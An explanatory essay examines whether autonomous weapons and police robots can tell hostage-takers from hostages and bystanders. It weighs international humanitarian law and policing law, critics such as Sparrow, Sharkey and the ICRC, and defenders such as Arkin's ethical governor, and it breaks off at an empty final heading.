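# Can autonomous systems tell hostage-takers from hostages and bystanders? Machine perception and human judgement in hostage and sniper situations

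## Who must be told apart in a standoff, and when force is lawful

Before police can lawfully shoot an armed attacker, they have to know which person is the attacker. This can be very hard in hostage-takings and sniper attacks, because people keep moving and may be close together or half hidden. Mistaking an innocent person for the attacker, or the reverse, can get someone killed. Cameras, drones and robots can now monitor such scenes alongside officers, but people disagree about how far to trust them. Some hold that no machine can distinguish an attacker from captives and bystanders. Some think machines could do it as well as people or better. Others want machines to report what they detect and people to decide.

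Suppose a man with a shotgun locks himself in a café with twenty other people. He phones the police and says he will start shooting unless a court frees his brother. Officers surround the building, but a few passers-by are still stuck in doorways across the street. This is a standoff, in which an armed person holds a place while police contain it. The man is a hostage-taker because he holds others by threat to force something from a third party, here the court. The twenty people are his hostages, those in the doorways are bystanders, and the police and paramedics are responders. On a roof opposite lies a marksman, an officer with a rifle who has instructions to watch the windows and to fire on command or if a life is at stake. Many police forces call this officer a "sniper", but it is clearer to keep that word for an attacker who fires from a concealed or distant position.

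Half an hour later, the man makes a waiter stand at the window holding a second, unloaded gun. Through his scope, the marksman sees an armed man in a building where someone has threatened to kill, but the waiter is still a hostage. A customer escapes through the kitchen and runs at the police line with one hand inside her coat. Without a list of who was in the café, an officer cannot be sure that she isn't an accomplice. Then the gunman lays his own weapon on a table and raises his hands. His surrender removes the justification for shooting him, but that justification may return within a second if he grabs the weapon again.

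A person's role in a standoff depends partly on earlier events, including who came in with the gun and who threatened whom into acting. Neither clothing nor a weapon in the hand is enough to establish that role.

### Four kinds of incident

News reports often conflate four kinds of incident that put different people at risk. In a hostage-taking, the attacker uses the captives as leverage, and they are also in the line of fire. When a barricaded person is alone, such as a man with a rifle who refuses to leave his flat, there is no one else inside to mistake for him, so for police, most of the difficulty is in making certain that he is alone.

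An active shooter is already attacking people when police arrive, and usually makes no demands. Officers have to find one armed person in a building full of people running away, some of whom may be off-duty police or licensed gun owners with weapons drawn. With a sniper, police first have to locate the shooter. They may know only that the shots are coming from one window in a row of forty, with residents behind the others.

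The type of incident can change as it unfolds. An active shooter who retreats into an office with survivors and starts making demands becomes a hostage-taker, and if the survivors escape, he becomes a barricaded person alone. Police apply the same legal test throughout, but the result can change because an active shooter is plainly an immediate danger to life, while a person barricaded alone may not be an immediate danger to anyone.

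### Lethal force in war

Two bodies of law govern killing by agents of a state. Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, whether a person may be killed depends first on which side they belong to. Under the law of policing, which comes from human rights law and national constitutions, it depends on what that particular person is about to do.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the central treaty on the conduct of war, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives (article 48). Combatants are the members of a party's organised armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. In *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of autonomous weapons, Brehm (2017) describes targeting under these rules as "categorical", meaning that soldiers may attack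 an enemy soldier because of his status, whether or not he threatens anyone at that moment, though lawyers dispute how far that permission extends.

Civilians, by contrast, lose their protection under article 51 only through their conduct, and only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) sets out the three-part test for direct participation that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2009. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction. The harm must follow directly, either in one causal step or because the act is an integral part of a coordinated operation. The act must also be designed to help or hinder a party to the conflict. A civilian who acts as a lookout at an ambush takes a direct part, but one who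 smuggles components for a bomb does not. By the same reasoning, a robber who seizes a café for money in the capital of a country at war is a criminal, not a participant in hostilities, because his crime has no connection with the war.

Civilians do not lose any protection by being held captive either. Fighters who use captives as shields break article 51(7), but under article 51(8) that breach does not release the attacking side from its own duties towards the captives. Under article 57, for example, whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The waiter with the unloaded gun seems to fail the ICRC's test at the first step, since he can harm nobody, but a soldier across the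 street cannot see that the gun is empty. The presumption in article 50 is meant for this kind of doubt, but it gives the soldier no way to resolve it.

Article 57 bars attacks that would cause civilians "excessive" harm in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander who foresees that an attack will kill two hostages may therefore still act lawfully if that advantage is large enough.

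Article 41 forbids attacking anyone, including a combatant, who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects anyone the attacker should have recognised as being in one of these conditions, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse. Article 37 prohibits faking a surrender to kill, injure or capture an enemy, because otherwise soldiers could not safely trust anyone who appeared to surrender. Critics of autonomous weapons press the question of how a machine would recognise a surrender.

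### Lethal force in policing

The rules on police use of force have no enemy category. The standard international text is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), which a congress on crime prevention drew up in Havana. It isn't a treaty, but according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many lawyers and courts regard its key norms as binding international law. Principle 4 puts non-violent means first, and the ICRC describes force in policing as an exceptional measure, for use only when other means fail.

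Principle 9 sets two tests for the use of firearms. The UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC, reads its first sentence as covering four situations: defending oneself or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, preventing an especially serious crime that gravely threatens life, arresting a person who presents such a danger and resists, and stopping that person's escape. In all four, less extreme means must be insufficient. The second test is stricter and allows officers to use a firearm with intent to kill only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". A marksman's aimed shot at a hostage-taker's head must meet this second test, so someone's life must depend on the shot, however grave the crime.

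Under the same United Nations principles, officers should also identify themselves and give a clear warning before firing, unless the warning would put lives at risk or be pointless (principle 10). A warning may well put lives at risk when a hostage-taker is holding a gun to a captive's head. A marksman who knows that an order to fire is manifestly unlawful, and has a reasonable chance to refuse it, cannot use the order as a defence (principle 26). These principles still apply during a public emergency (principle 8).

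The European case law that Brehm reviews suggests that a police force cannot simply declare anybody holding a gun inside a cordon a threat. In cases from the buffer zone that divides Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights did not accept that ignoring a warning, carrying a suspected weapon or wearing the other side's uniform was enough. The authorities still had to judge whether lethal force was absolutely necessary against that individual in those circumstances. On this reading, the waiter at the window keeps his full protection, even if he is holding a gun, until an officer has reasonable grounds to believe that he is about to kill or seriously injure someone.

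American constitutional law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in October 1974, a Memphis officer, Elton Hymon, answered a call about a break-in and saw Edward Garner run across the back yard to a fence. Garner was fifteen and had taken a purse and ten dollars. By flashlight Hymon could see his face and hands and was "reasonably sure" that he had no weapon. When Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. A Tennessee statute allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled.

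The Court struck that statute down as far as it covered unarmed suspects who pose no danger. An officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if nothing less will prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause, meaning reasonable factual grounds, to believe there is a significant danger that the suspect will kill or badly hurt someone. Suspicion of a felony is not enough. Tennessee's side objected that the rule would force police to make impossible split-second judgements about facts they cannot know. The justices answered that officers already make judgements just as hard, and that it would be no easier in the field to tell a felony from a misdemeanour, which can depend on the exact value of stolen goods.

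*Garner* is somewhat looser than the Havana text. It allows police to shoot to stop a person from escaping if they have probable cause to believe that the person has inflicted or threatened serious physical harm, and if they give a warning where feasible. An American officer might therefore lawfully shoot a hostage-taker who has just wounded a captive and is running away, if nothing else will stop him. The last sentence of principle 9 would require the same officer to show that the shot was unavoidable to protect life.

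In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back a judge must look when deciding whether an officer's use of force was lawful. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots into the car without being able to see inside. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and found the shooting lawful. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that method and held that a judge must weigh all the circumstances known to the officer, with no time limit, because earlier events may show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as a threat or as harmless.

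That reasoning applies to the café. If a negotiator heard the gunman order the waiter to pick up the second gun, and passed it on, a reasonable marksman would take the armed figure at the window for a captive. If shots had come from that window earlier, the marksman would have reason to see the same figure as a threat. The justices sent the question of whether Felix had acted reasonably back to the lower courts. They also left open how to treat an officer who helped to create the danger, which matters to any team that storms a building.

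Most standoffs fall under human rights law, the stricter of the two bodies of law, because they happen outside armed conflict. The ICRC points out that the law of war applies only during armed conflict, whereas human rights law applies in both peace and war. A man who takes hostages to get his brother out of prison is not a party to an armed conflict, and neither is a cornered robber or a lone gunman on a roof, even if the state sends soldiers instead of police. Brehm argues that even in a war zone, policing standards govern anything a state does other than fight the enemy, such as guarding prisoners or patrolling a border.

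The ICRC webinar *Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (2014) began with the observation that armed forces increasingly do police work during conflicts and that the line between policing and combat can be hard to draw. If an organised armed group at war with a government seized a theatre in the capital, lawyers could argue for either set of rules, and the choice would affect how much a rescue could lawfully endanger the hostages.

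### How much a person decides

Both bodies of law place their duties on people, so it matters which decisions are left to a person when a machine takes part. A remote-controlled system, such as a police robot that an officer drives into the café by radio, uses force only when the person steering it from a distance decides to. A semi-autonomous system can move, search or flag what it finds by itself, but it needs a person's approval before any use of force. For example, a drone might find its own way through the kitchen, mark every figure holding a long object, and then wait for approval. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force before it happens.

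A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the core problem is that something in the environment triggers the weapon, so the user does not know or choose the exact target, time or place. Landmines are a crude precursor. Brehm recounts the case of Erkan Erol, a boy who lost a leg after following his sheep into a minefield around a Turkish security post. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to life even though there were fences and warning signs.

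Whether a system counts as autonomous depends more on how people and the system share control than on its hardware. Saito and colleagues illustrate this with hacking software. In one of their scenarios, a hacker reviews and approves each step that an AI agent proposes. In another, the hacker gives a group of agents a goal and leaves them to pursue it unsupervised.

Christof Heyns, a former UN rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, imagined a weapon that uses facial recognition to fire at one known hostage-taker when he shows himself for a split second. People would choose the target and leave the timing of the shot to the machine. Brehm leaves open whether human rights law could permit this, and notes that people would be supervising constantly within very narrow limits of time and place. Whether that counts as human control is the kind of question that has proved difficult in US weapons policy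 and international treaty talks.

### Counting mistakes

A few measures let us compare machines with people. In an example with invented figures, software looks at everyone in a café and flags those it classes as hostage-takers. It flags 90 percent of real hostage-takers and wrongly flags 5 percent of captives. The software is run on a hundred incidents like the one above, with 100 gunmen and 2,000 captives in total.

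The software flags 90 of the 100 gunmen and misses ten, so its recall, the share of real threats it flags, is 90 percent. It also raises false alarms on 100 captives, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 90 out of 190, or about 47 percent. A marksman who fired at every flag would hit captives more often than gunmen, even though the software's error rates seem respectable.

The reason is the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among the people examined. In the café it is one in 21. Point the same software at a city crowd of 20,010 people, ten of them gunmen, and it finds nine while flagging 1,000 harmless people, so that fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f* among harmless people, the relation is:

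precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Designers can usually make a system more cautious by having it flag only people with high scores, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. Software that never flagged anybody would be right about 20 of the 21 people in the café, or 95 percent, but would miss the gunman.

Judges use base rates too. In *Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that only 3.8 percent of the country's burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violent crime. Hymon had good reason to think the boy on the fence was a burglar, but that was weak evidence that the boy would hurt anyone.

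## The case that machines cannot make the distinction

Most people who argue that machines cannot tell attackers from everyone else have written about war and about weapons that fire without human approval. Much of their argument also applies to the café. The waiter with the unloaded gun is a hostage because of what the gunman forced him to do, but a camera on the roof opposite records only a man with a gun.

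### Recognising a surrender

Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) is the most careful version of the argument. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, accepts that autonomous weapons can identify military objects in some settings, since existing systems could already distinguish a tank from a civilian lorry. He asks whether such a weapon could recognise that an enemy has surrendered and is therefore protected by article 41.

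Part of the difficulty is perception. Robots had long struggled to build a model of their surroundings from sensor data, and battlefields add smoke, fog and bad light. Finding armed people might still be manageable. Sparrow sketches a detector that treats every body-sized heat signature as an enemy soldier if it is within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. In the café, that rule would pick out the waiter along with the gunman. To recognise a surrender, the machine must also detect that the person has dropped the weapon, left cover and put his hands up.

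Context makes this harder, because no single gesture means surrender everywhere. A tank crew reverses the turret, opens the hatches and climbs on top of the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Two armies may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising a surrender means recognising several intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent. The last intention matters because surrender works rather like a promise. Giving the sign sincerely, in the right conditions, changes the soldier's status, and from then on nobody may attack him.

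A weapon that treated every raised hand as a surrender would also be easy to deceive, since soldiers could put their hands up whenever it came near and resume fighting once it left. After one such trick, it would need some way to judge whether the same people were sincere the next time. Sparrow credits Shane Dunn, an Australian defence scientist, with the point that honest surrenders cause problems too. If soldiers surrender to a robot that cannot take prisoners and no troops come to collect them, they are within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Once both sides know this, they may suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick.

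People also miss surrenders, and Sparrow describes three standards a machine might have to meet. It might have to do as well as soldiers actually do in the field. It might have to do as well as a conscientious soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check, which is more demanding because real soldiers are sometimes careless. Or it might have to come close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered. He argues that someone who cares only about reducing the harm of war should accept a machine that matches actual soldiers, while someone who thinks each surrendered person has a right to be spared should insist on at least the standard of the conscientious soldier. He doesn't choose between the standards. In 2015 he thought machines might be years away from matching even actual soldiers in some settings.

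Sparrow also examines ways around the problem:

- **Human permission.** If a person approves every attack, the weapon no longer has to recognise surrender. It also loses its speed and its ability to work without a radio link, and it stops being autonomous.
- **Firing only at people who are shooting.** Enemy soldiers would learn to hold their fire whenever the machine was near, which is perfectly lawful.
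- **Surrender beacons.** Warships and aircraft could carry a transmitter with an agreed signal, but militias probably would not, and a soldier who had lost his beacon might be unable to give himself up.
- **Restricting the setting.** Sparrow thinks this the most promising option, because in tank or submarine warfare the signals are few and fairly standard.

The last option is little help to police. Sparrow considers fighting infantry or irregular forces in cities the hardest setting, and a hostage-taking is more like that than like a battle at sea. The gunman in the café has no military training and no agreed signal to give.

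Sparrow also draws a distinction based on time. A torpedo may run for as long as forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders on the way, he regards its sinking as a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired it had checked beforehand. He calls this a tight leash. A weapon on a long leash loiters or chooses among targets that nobody has looked at, so the machine has to recognise surrender instead of the person. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about whether that could ever be ethical.

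Heyns imagines a weapon that waits for the face of one known hostage-taker. If its software matched only the face, it would shoot him even if he had come out to surrender, perhaps hours after police chose him as the target. Police would therefore have less control over the weapon than choosing its target seems to give them.

### No definition of a civilian

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made a broader case for a ban in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He argued that robots lack three things they would need to comply with the rule of distinction. The first is adequate sensing. He wrote that cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might establish that something is a human, but not much else. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dives onto enemy radars, can discriminate only in a limited way. It checks each signal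 against a database, but it cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

Sharkey's second point is that a computer can carry out any procedure somebody can write down in enough detail, but nobody has written one for identifying a civilian. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called the lack of a programmable definition the "more basic problem".

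Both points are weaker now than when they were made. By 2019 the ICRC was listing, among the tasks of vision software, estimating body position, recognising people by their walk and classifying behaviour. A camera system can therefore detect more than just the presence of a human, though how accurately is a separate question. Machine learning has also weakened the argument from definitions, because software can learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures without a programmer having to write down what a cat looks like.

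Someone still has to supply the labels, however. A person can label a cat from the picture alone, but often has to know what happened beforehand to label a hostage, because footage of the waiter and footage of the gunman could look much the same. In this form, Sharkey's argument is about missing information, and it applies equally to a person who has only the same footage.

The third gap is in common sense and awareness of the situation. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) illustrates it with two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and hold fire. An autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Apart from the toys, those detections would be correct, but the weapon would misinterpret them. Trained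 people sometimes make this mistake too, so the example does not by itself show that machines would do worse.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the argument to policing and adds that people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know how to act towards an armed robot may show fear or anxiety, which the software could classify as threatening. If so, a system that performed well on recordings of people facing human officers might do worse once police deployed it.

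Sharkey and Suchman also warn against taking the names of programs at face value. They borrow the point from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who complained that researchers may mislead others and themselves by calling a routine "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Similarly, a program that its makers call a surrender detector may detect only raised arms.

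### Whether anyone can foresee what the machine will do

The ICRC's objection depends less on how often machines make mistakes than on whether people can predict what they will do. *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) points out that a match between sensor data and a generalised "target profile" triggers the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting of technical experts, separates reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A machine could have an excellent record over a thousand incidents and still leave a police commander unable to say what it would do in this café.

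According to the ICRC, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in its results, because events around it trigger the attack. Machine learning adds uncertainty about the process, since users often cannot find out how the software reached its output. One reason for concern is what computer scientists call the semantic gap. A vision program processes a picture of a cat as a large array of numbers representing pixels, without any concept of a cat. A program trained on pictures of cats on chairs may miss cats anywhere else, or classify a chair as a cat. By analogy, software trained on footage in which the person with the gun is nearly always the attacker might have learned only to find guns, and it would then misclassify the waiter.

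People can also exploit such weaknesses. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. The ICRC notes that such tricks aren't always easy, because they have to work from different angles and distances and may fool one program but not another. A hostage-taker could use a cruder method, such as handing a captive a gun.

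The ICRC accepts that tight limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, area and time of operation make its effects more predictable. A siege meets some of those conditions, since it is confined to one building and usually to a limited period. But the people inside are close together, moving and frightened, and the ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war outside "the simplest of environments".

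People are unpredictable too, and marksmen cannot always explain a split-second decision, so the ICRC's argument also has to assume that commanders can anticipate and correct people better than software. That assumption has some support, because marksmen have training and orders, and commanders can ask them by radio what they see. It could become weaker if engineers found reliable ways to explain and test what vision software does.

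### Failing now and failing forever

Critics of autonomous weapons often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that present systems fail to tell hostage-takers from hostages and bystanders. The second is that no system could, because the judgement requires understanding other minds.

To show that present systems fail, someone has to measure their errors on the right task, in conditions like those of a real incident, and against a stated standard such as one of Sparrow's three. The results also go out of date. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) records an expert meeting at which Sharkey said that automatic target recognition worked only in uncluttered scenes, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea, and that methods for judging whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks machines may eventually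 obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, agreed at the meeting that recognising people who are out of the fight was still an unsolved problem. That a leading critic and a leading defender largely agreed is good evidence about the technology in 2014, but it cannot settle what systems can do in 2026.

The claim that no machine could ever make this distinction requires an argument about minds. In 2012 Human Rights Watch drew on such an argument by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. They point out that where not everyone present is a combatant, identifying the combatants often requires attributing intentions to people. Human Rights Watch adds that one way to do this is to understand a person's emotional state. Guarini and Bello argue that a system without emotions could not use its own states to predict other people's emotions or actions. Human Rights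 Watch concluded that no technological fix could give weapons the necessary ability to relate to people.

The premise about intentions is sound, and the café case supports it. The step from there to emotions is weaker, because it rules out only one method, predicting others by consulting oneself. A doctor can recognise an epileptic seizure without ever having had one. The conclusion requires that no amount of outward evidence, such as posture, speech, earlier actions and witness reports, could replace fellow feeling, and that no machine could ever acquire whatever is missing, but nobody in this debate has shown either.

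Most of the critics don't claim that machines could never make the distinction. Sparrow says that nothing in principle prevents a machine from recognising surrender, since people can do it, although he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Sharkey suspects that discrimination at a human level may be computationally intractable, but he concedes in a footnote that an unforeseen development could change his mind. Human Rights Watch has softened its wording. Its 2025 report argues that an autonomous weapon might misread signs of a threat "at least at this point", and separately that a machine seems unlikely ever to interpret people as accurately as a person does. It adds that killing by machine would violate human dignity even if the technical problems were solved, an objection that would apply even to a machine that never mistook a hostage for a hostage-taker.

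### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

One reply to Sparrow is that soldiers already surrender to machines. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's account of capturing more than 250 soldiers in an operation that used armoured carriers packed with explosives and robots dropped behind Russian lines. *Nächste Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, from the German news site news.de, describes Russian soldiers apparently surrendering to drones, which Ukraine uses to break their morale.

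But the ground robots were remote-controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), a German newspaper report on the same operation. An operator therefore almost certainly made the judgement that a man with his hands up was really surrendering. The evidence on drones is less direct. Heller (2023), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, noted that Lancet and Punisher attack drones normally operate under human supervision, and that it was unclear whether anyone had used them fully autonomously.

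Headlines can obscure whether people control the robots. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) covered an assault that Russian drones defeated. "Zero soldiers" means that no infantry advanced with the robots, but operators may have controlled every one of them from a distance.

The captures do bear on a narrower point that Sparrow discusses. Stephen Coleman, who writes on military ethics, holds that a surrender requires a unit able to accept it and take control of the prisoners, which would mean that nobody could surrender to an autonomous weapon operating alone. The Ukrainian operation suggests that a soldier can surrender without the enemy physically present, provided that people are watching through the machine and somebody can take him prisoner afterwards. However, the figure of 250 counts only successes, so it would omit any soldier killed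 because an operator misread his attempt to surrender.

Recordings from such operations could help to test Sparrow's argument. Researchers would have to run recognition software on the video without giving it the operators' decisions, then count the genuine surrenders it missed and the false ones it accepted.

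## The case that machines could make it as well as people or better

People who defend autonomous weapons usually begin with how badly soldiers perform. Tired, frightened or angry soldiers kill civilians, and sometimes each other. A machine that made the same mistakes less often would save lives even if it understood nothing about the people in front of it. The comparison is with the lowest of Sparrow's standards, what soldiers actually do in the field, which a machine could beat while still making many mistakes.

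### A robot can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology set out the best-known version of this argument at the ICRC's 2014 meeting. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may die while finding out, so some soldiers shoot first. A robot can hold its fire, because the army loses only equipment if the figure turns out to be an enemy. The robot can also move closer for a better view, or draw fire to reveal who is shooting.

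Arkin adds that a robot feels neither fear nor anger, so it won't take revenge for a dead friend. It could carry radar that detects people through walls, and combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can. It would also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In *Out of the Loop*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) note that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack. They also cite American fighter pilots who looked at two US Army helicopters from close range over Iraq in 1994, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

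The Vincennes case is better evidence for trusting instruments than for letting them fire. The ship's computers measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but measuring altitude is much simpler than working out who was on board.

The point about self-protection also applies well to police work. When the customer runs out of the café with one hand inside her coat, an officer at the police line may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot, and may die if he guesses wrong. A robot sent to meet her could let her come right up to it. In *Barnes v. Felix*, the lower courts excused the shooting because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably have feared for his life, a justification that could not have applied to a robot.

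The argument that a robot can wait to be certain because it has no life of its own to protect applies less well to the marksman's shot. When the gunman holds his shotgun to a captive's head, waiting puts the captive at risk. The marksman on the roof opposite is already fairly safe, so fear for his own life probably isn't what would make him shoot the wrong person.

In notes for The World (2013), an American public radio programme, Arkin suggested using such robots alongside troops for specialised jobs like countering snipers and clearing buildings. He intended them for total war and not for places with high concentrations of civilians, although both jobs sound close to police work. The café is such a place, since twenty of the 21 people in it are hostages. At the ICRC meeting he said that machines could ultimately outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and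 he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and his students also built a prototype of the software that would hold a robot's fire. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. It sits between the program that proposes a shot and the hardware that would fire it, and works roughly as follows:

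1. Perception software labels each possible target, for instance as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attaches a measure of certainty. Below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better view.
2. The governor turns the sensor data into logical statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the orders for the mission. One forbids firing at a target near a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the shot.
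4. It looks for an order that requires firing. Without one, it blocks the shot even if nothing prohibits it.
5. It searches through weapons and firing positions for a combination that would stop the target with the least harm to anyone else, and blocks the shot if every option would do too much.

If someone the robot has identified as a target surrenders or is wounded, the program reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take them prisoner.

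The robot therefore holds its fire unless several separate conditions are met, which is a sensible default. One could easily sketch a police version that prohibits firing when a captive is in the way and requires an order that applies only when someone is about to be killed. But all the later steps depend on the labels from step 1, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate labelling was a major assumption of their work. If the perception software labels the waiter a hostage-taker with 97 percent certainty, the robot can still shoot a hostage even when the rest of the governor works perfectly.

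The team tested the prototype only in simulation. *Ethical Robots*, a news article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, reported that it was unclear whether or when the US Defense Department intended to use the system.

In the invented café example, a single flag is right about 47 percent of the time, or odds of 18 to 20. A governor with a threshold of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, would hold fire.

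Not having to hurry is a major advantage for a robot because it can look again. The software is 18 times as likely to flag a gunman as a captive. If each look were independent, a second flag would raise the odds that the person is a gunman to about 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent, and a third would raise the probability above 99 percent.

But the looks are independent only if the errors come from temporary conditions, such as poor light or a chair in the way. The waiter is holding a real gun in every frame, so if the software mistakes armed people for hostage-takers, a hundred looks will produce the same wrong answer. A program that treated the looks as independent would assign that answer a higher probability after each one.

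### A lorry and some sickles

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller complain that both sides of the debate discuss the limits of machines at length but rarely compare machines with soldiers. They propose breaking each legal duty into the mental tasks it requires, then asking how well people and machines perform each task, now and in future. They apply this method to two scenarios.

In one example, an attacker sees a parked civilian lorry loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, he has to recognise that it is a vehicle, not a gun emplacement; a lorry, not a tank; and civilian, not military. He also has to recognise that its cargo isn't ammunition. Soldiers can fail at this because they are doing several things at once, such as aiming while listening to orders, and because gunners tend to see the enemy when they expect to.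 Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually do better, since it doesn't tire or become overloaded in this way.

The other scenario is a real incident from Afghanistan. A group of women and girls were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where Americans had previously come under attack. American soldiers mistook them for men, because they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and wounded four others, aged between six and seventeen. To recognise them as civilians, an attacker would have had to identify their ordinary clothes, the absence of any military emblem, the cutting of grass, and the sickles. Trabucco and Heller cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, a bias they don't expect in an armed machine. They again conclude that machines might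 eventually outperform soldiers, but they describe judgement as perhaps the hardest skill for a machine and say that only further research could settle either case.

The sickles are the more persuasive example. Much of what went wrong was a failure to see properly, and a machine that could tell a sickle from a rifle might have prevented the shooting. A machine that could tell a phone from a weapon might likewise prevent the shooting of an escaping hostage. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan as evidence that machines can recognise weapons. This commercial security system identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway with nearly 95 percent accuracy, but a doorway is a much easier setting than a crowded café.

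They are less convincing when they say a machine will not assume civilians are fighters just because it expects to find the enemy. Software trained mostly on footage of armed attackers can develop much the same bias as the soldiers had.

Their method works well on the café example, but the result is less encouraging. To avoid shooting the waiter, an officer or a machine would have to recognise the gun, find out whether it is loaded and who gave it to him, and judge whether he is about to hurt anyone. Sharper vision helps mainly with recognising the gun, and because the waiter does have one, recognising it correctly doesn't show whether he is a threat.

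### Judging people by what they do

Heller, one of the pair, wrote a longer article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, which answers Sparrow's claim that recognising a surrender means recognising intentions. Heller argues that under the law of war only the outward act counts. The ICRC's commentary on article 41 lists the usual signs, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands, or coming out of shelter with a white flag. A soldier who privately wants to stop fighting but gives no sign remains a lawful target. One who gives the sign is protected, even if the enemy suspects a trick, until he does something hostile such as reaching for his weapon. A machine would therefore have to detect hands, flags and guns, but would not have to work out what the soldier intends.

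Sparrow worried that fake surrenders would fool machines. Heller replies that they have fooled human soldiers too, or nobody would still attempt them. A machine with no life to protect could also wait longer to see whether someone reaches for a gun. This is a good answer where the signals of surrender are standard and visible, but a weaker one for someone who is trying to surrender and is too frightened or confused to do it in a recognised way.

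Heller also works through Human Rights Watch's example of the children with toy guns. If the guns are visibly toys, the task is recognising an object, which machines do well. If the guns look real but the mother is shouting at the children to stop playing, the task is understanding speech, and software may know her language when the soldier doesn't. If she shouts nothing that clear, Heller concedes that a soldier would be better at recognising that the children are playing. He adds that an exhausted and terrified recruit may still fail to use that ability.

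The waiter could also shout that his gun is empty, and software could translate if necessary. But an accomplice could shout the same thing, so somebody would still have to decide whether to believe him.

Heller's argument also depends on a rule of war that police do not have. Soldiers may attack an enemy because of his status, so recognising uniforms and surrenders helps them a great deal. Police have to predict what a particular person is about to do. Sometimes a visible act is enough, as when a man who has just shot one captive aims at another. But a hostage-taker may point a gun at people for hours to bargain, and a camera alone may not show when he has decided to fire.

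### Weapons that can't distinguish at all

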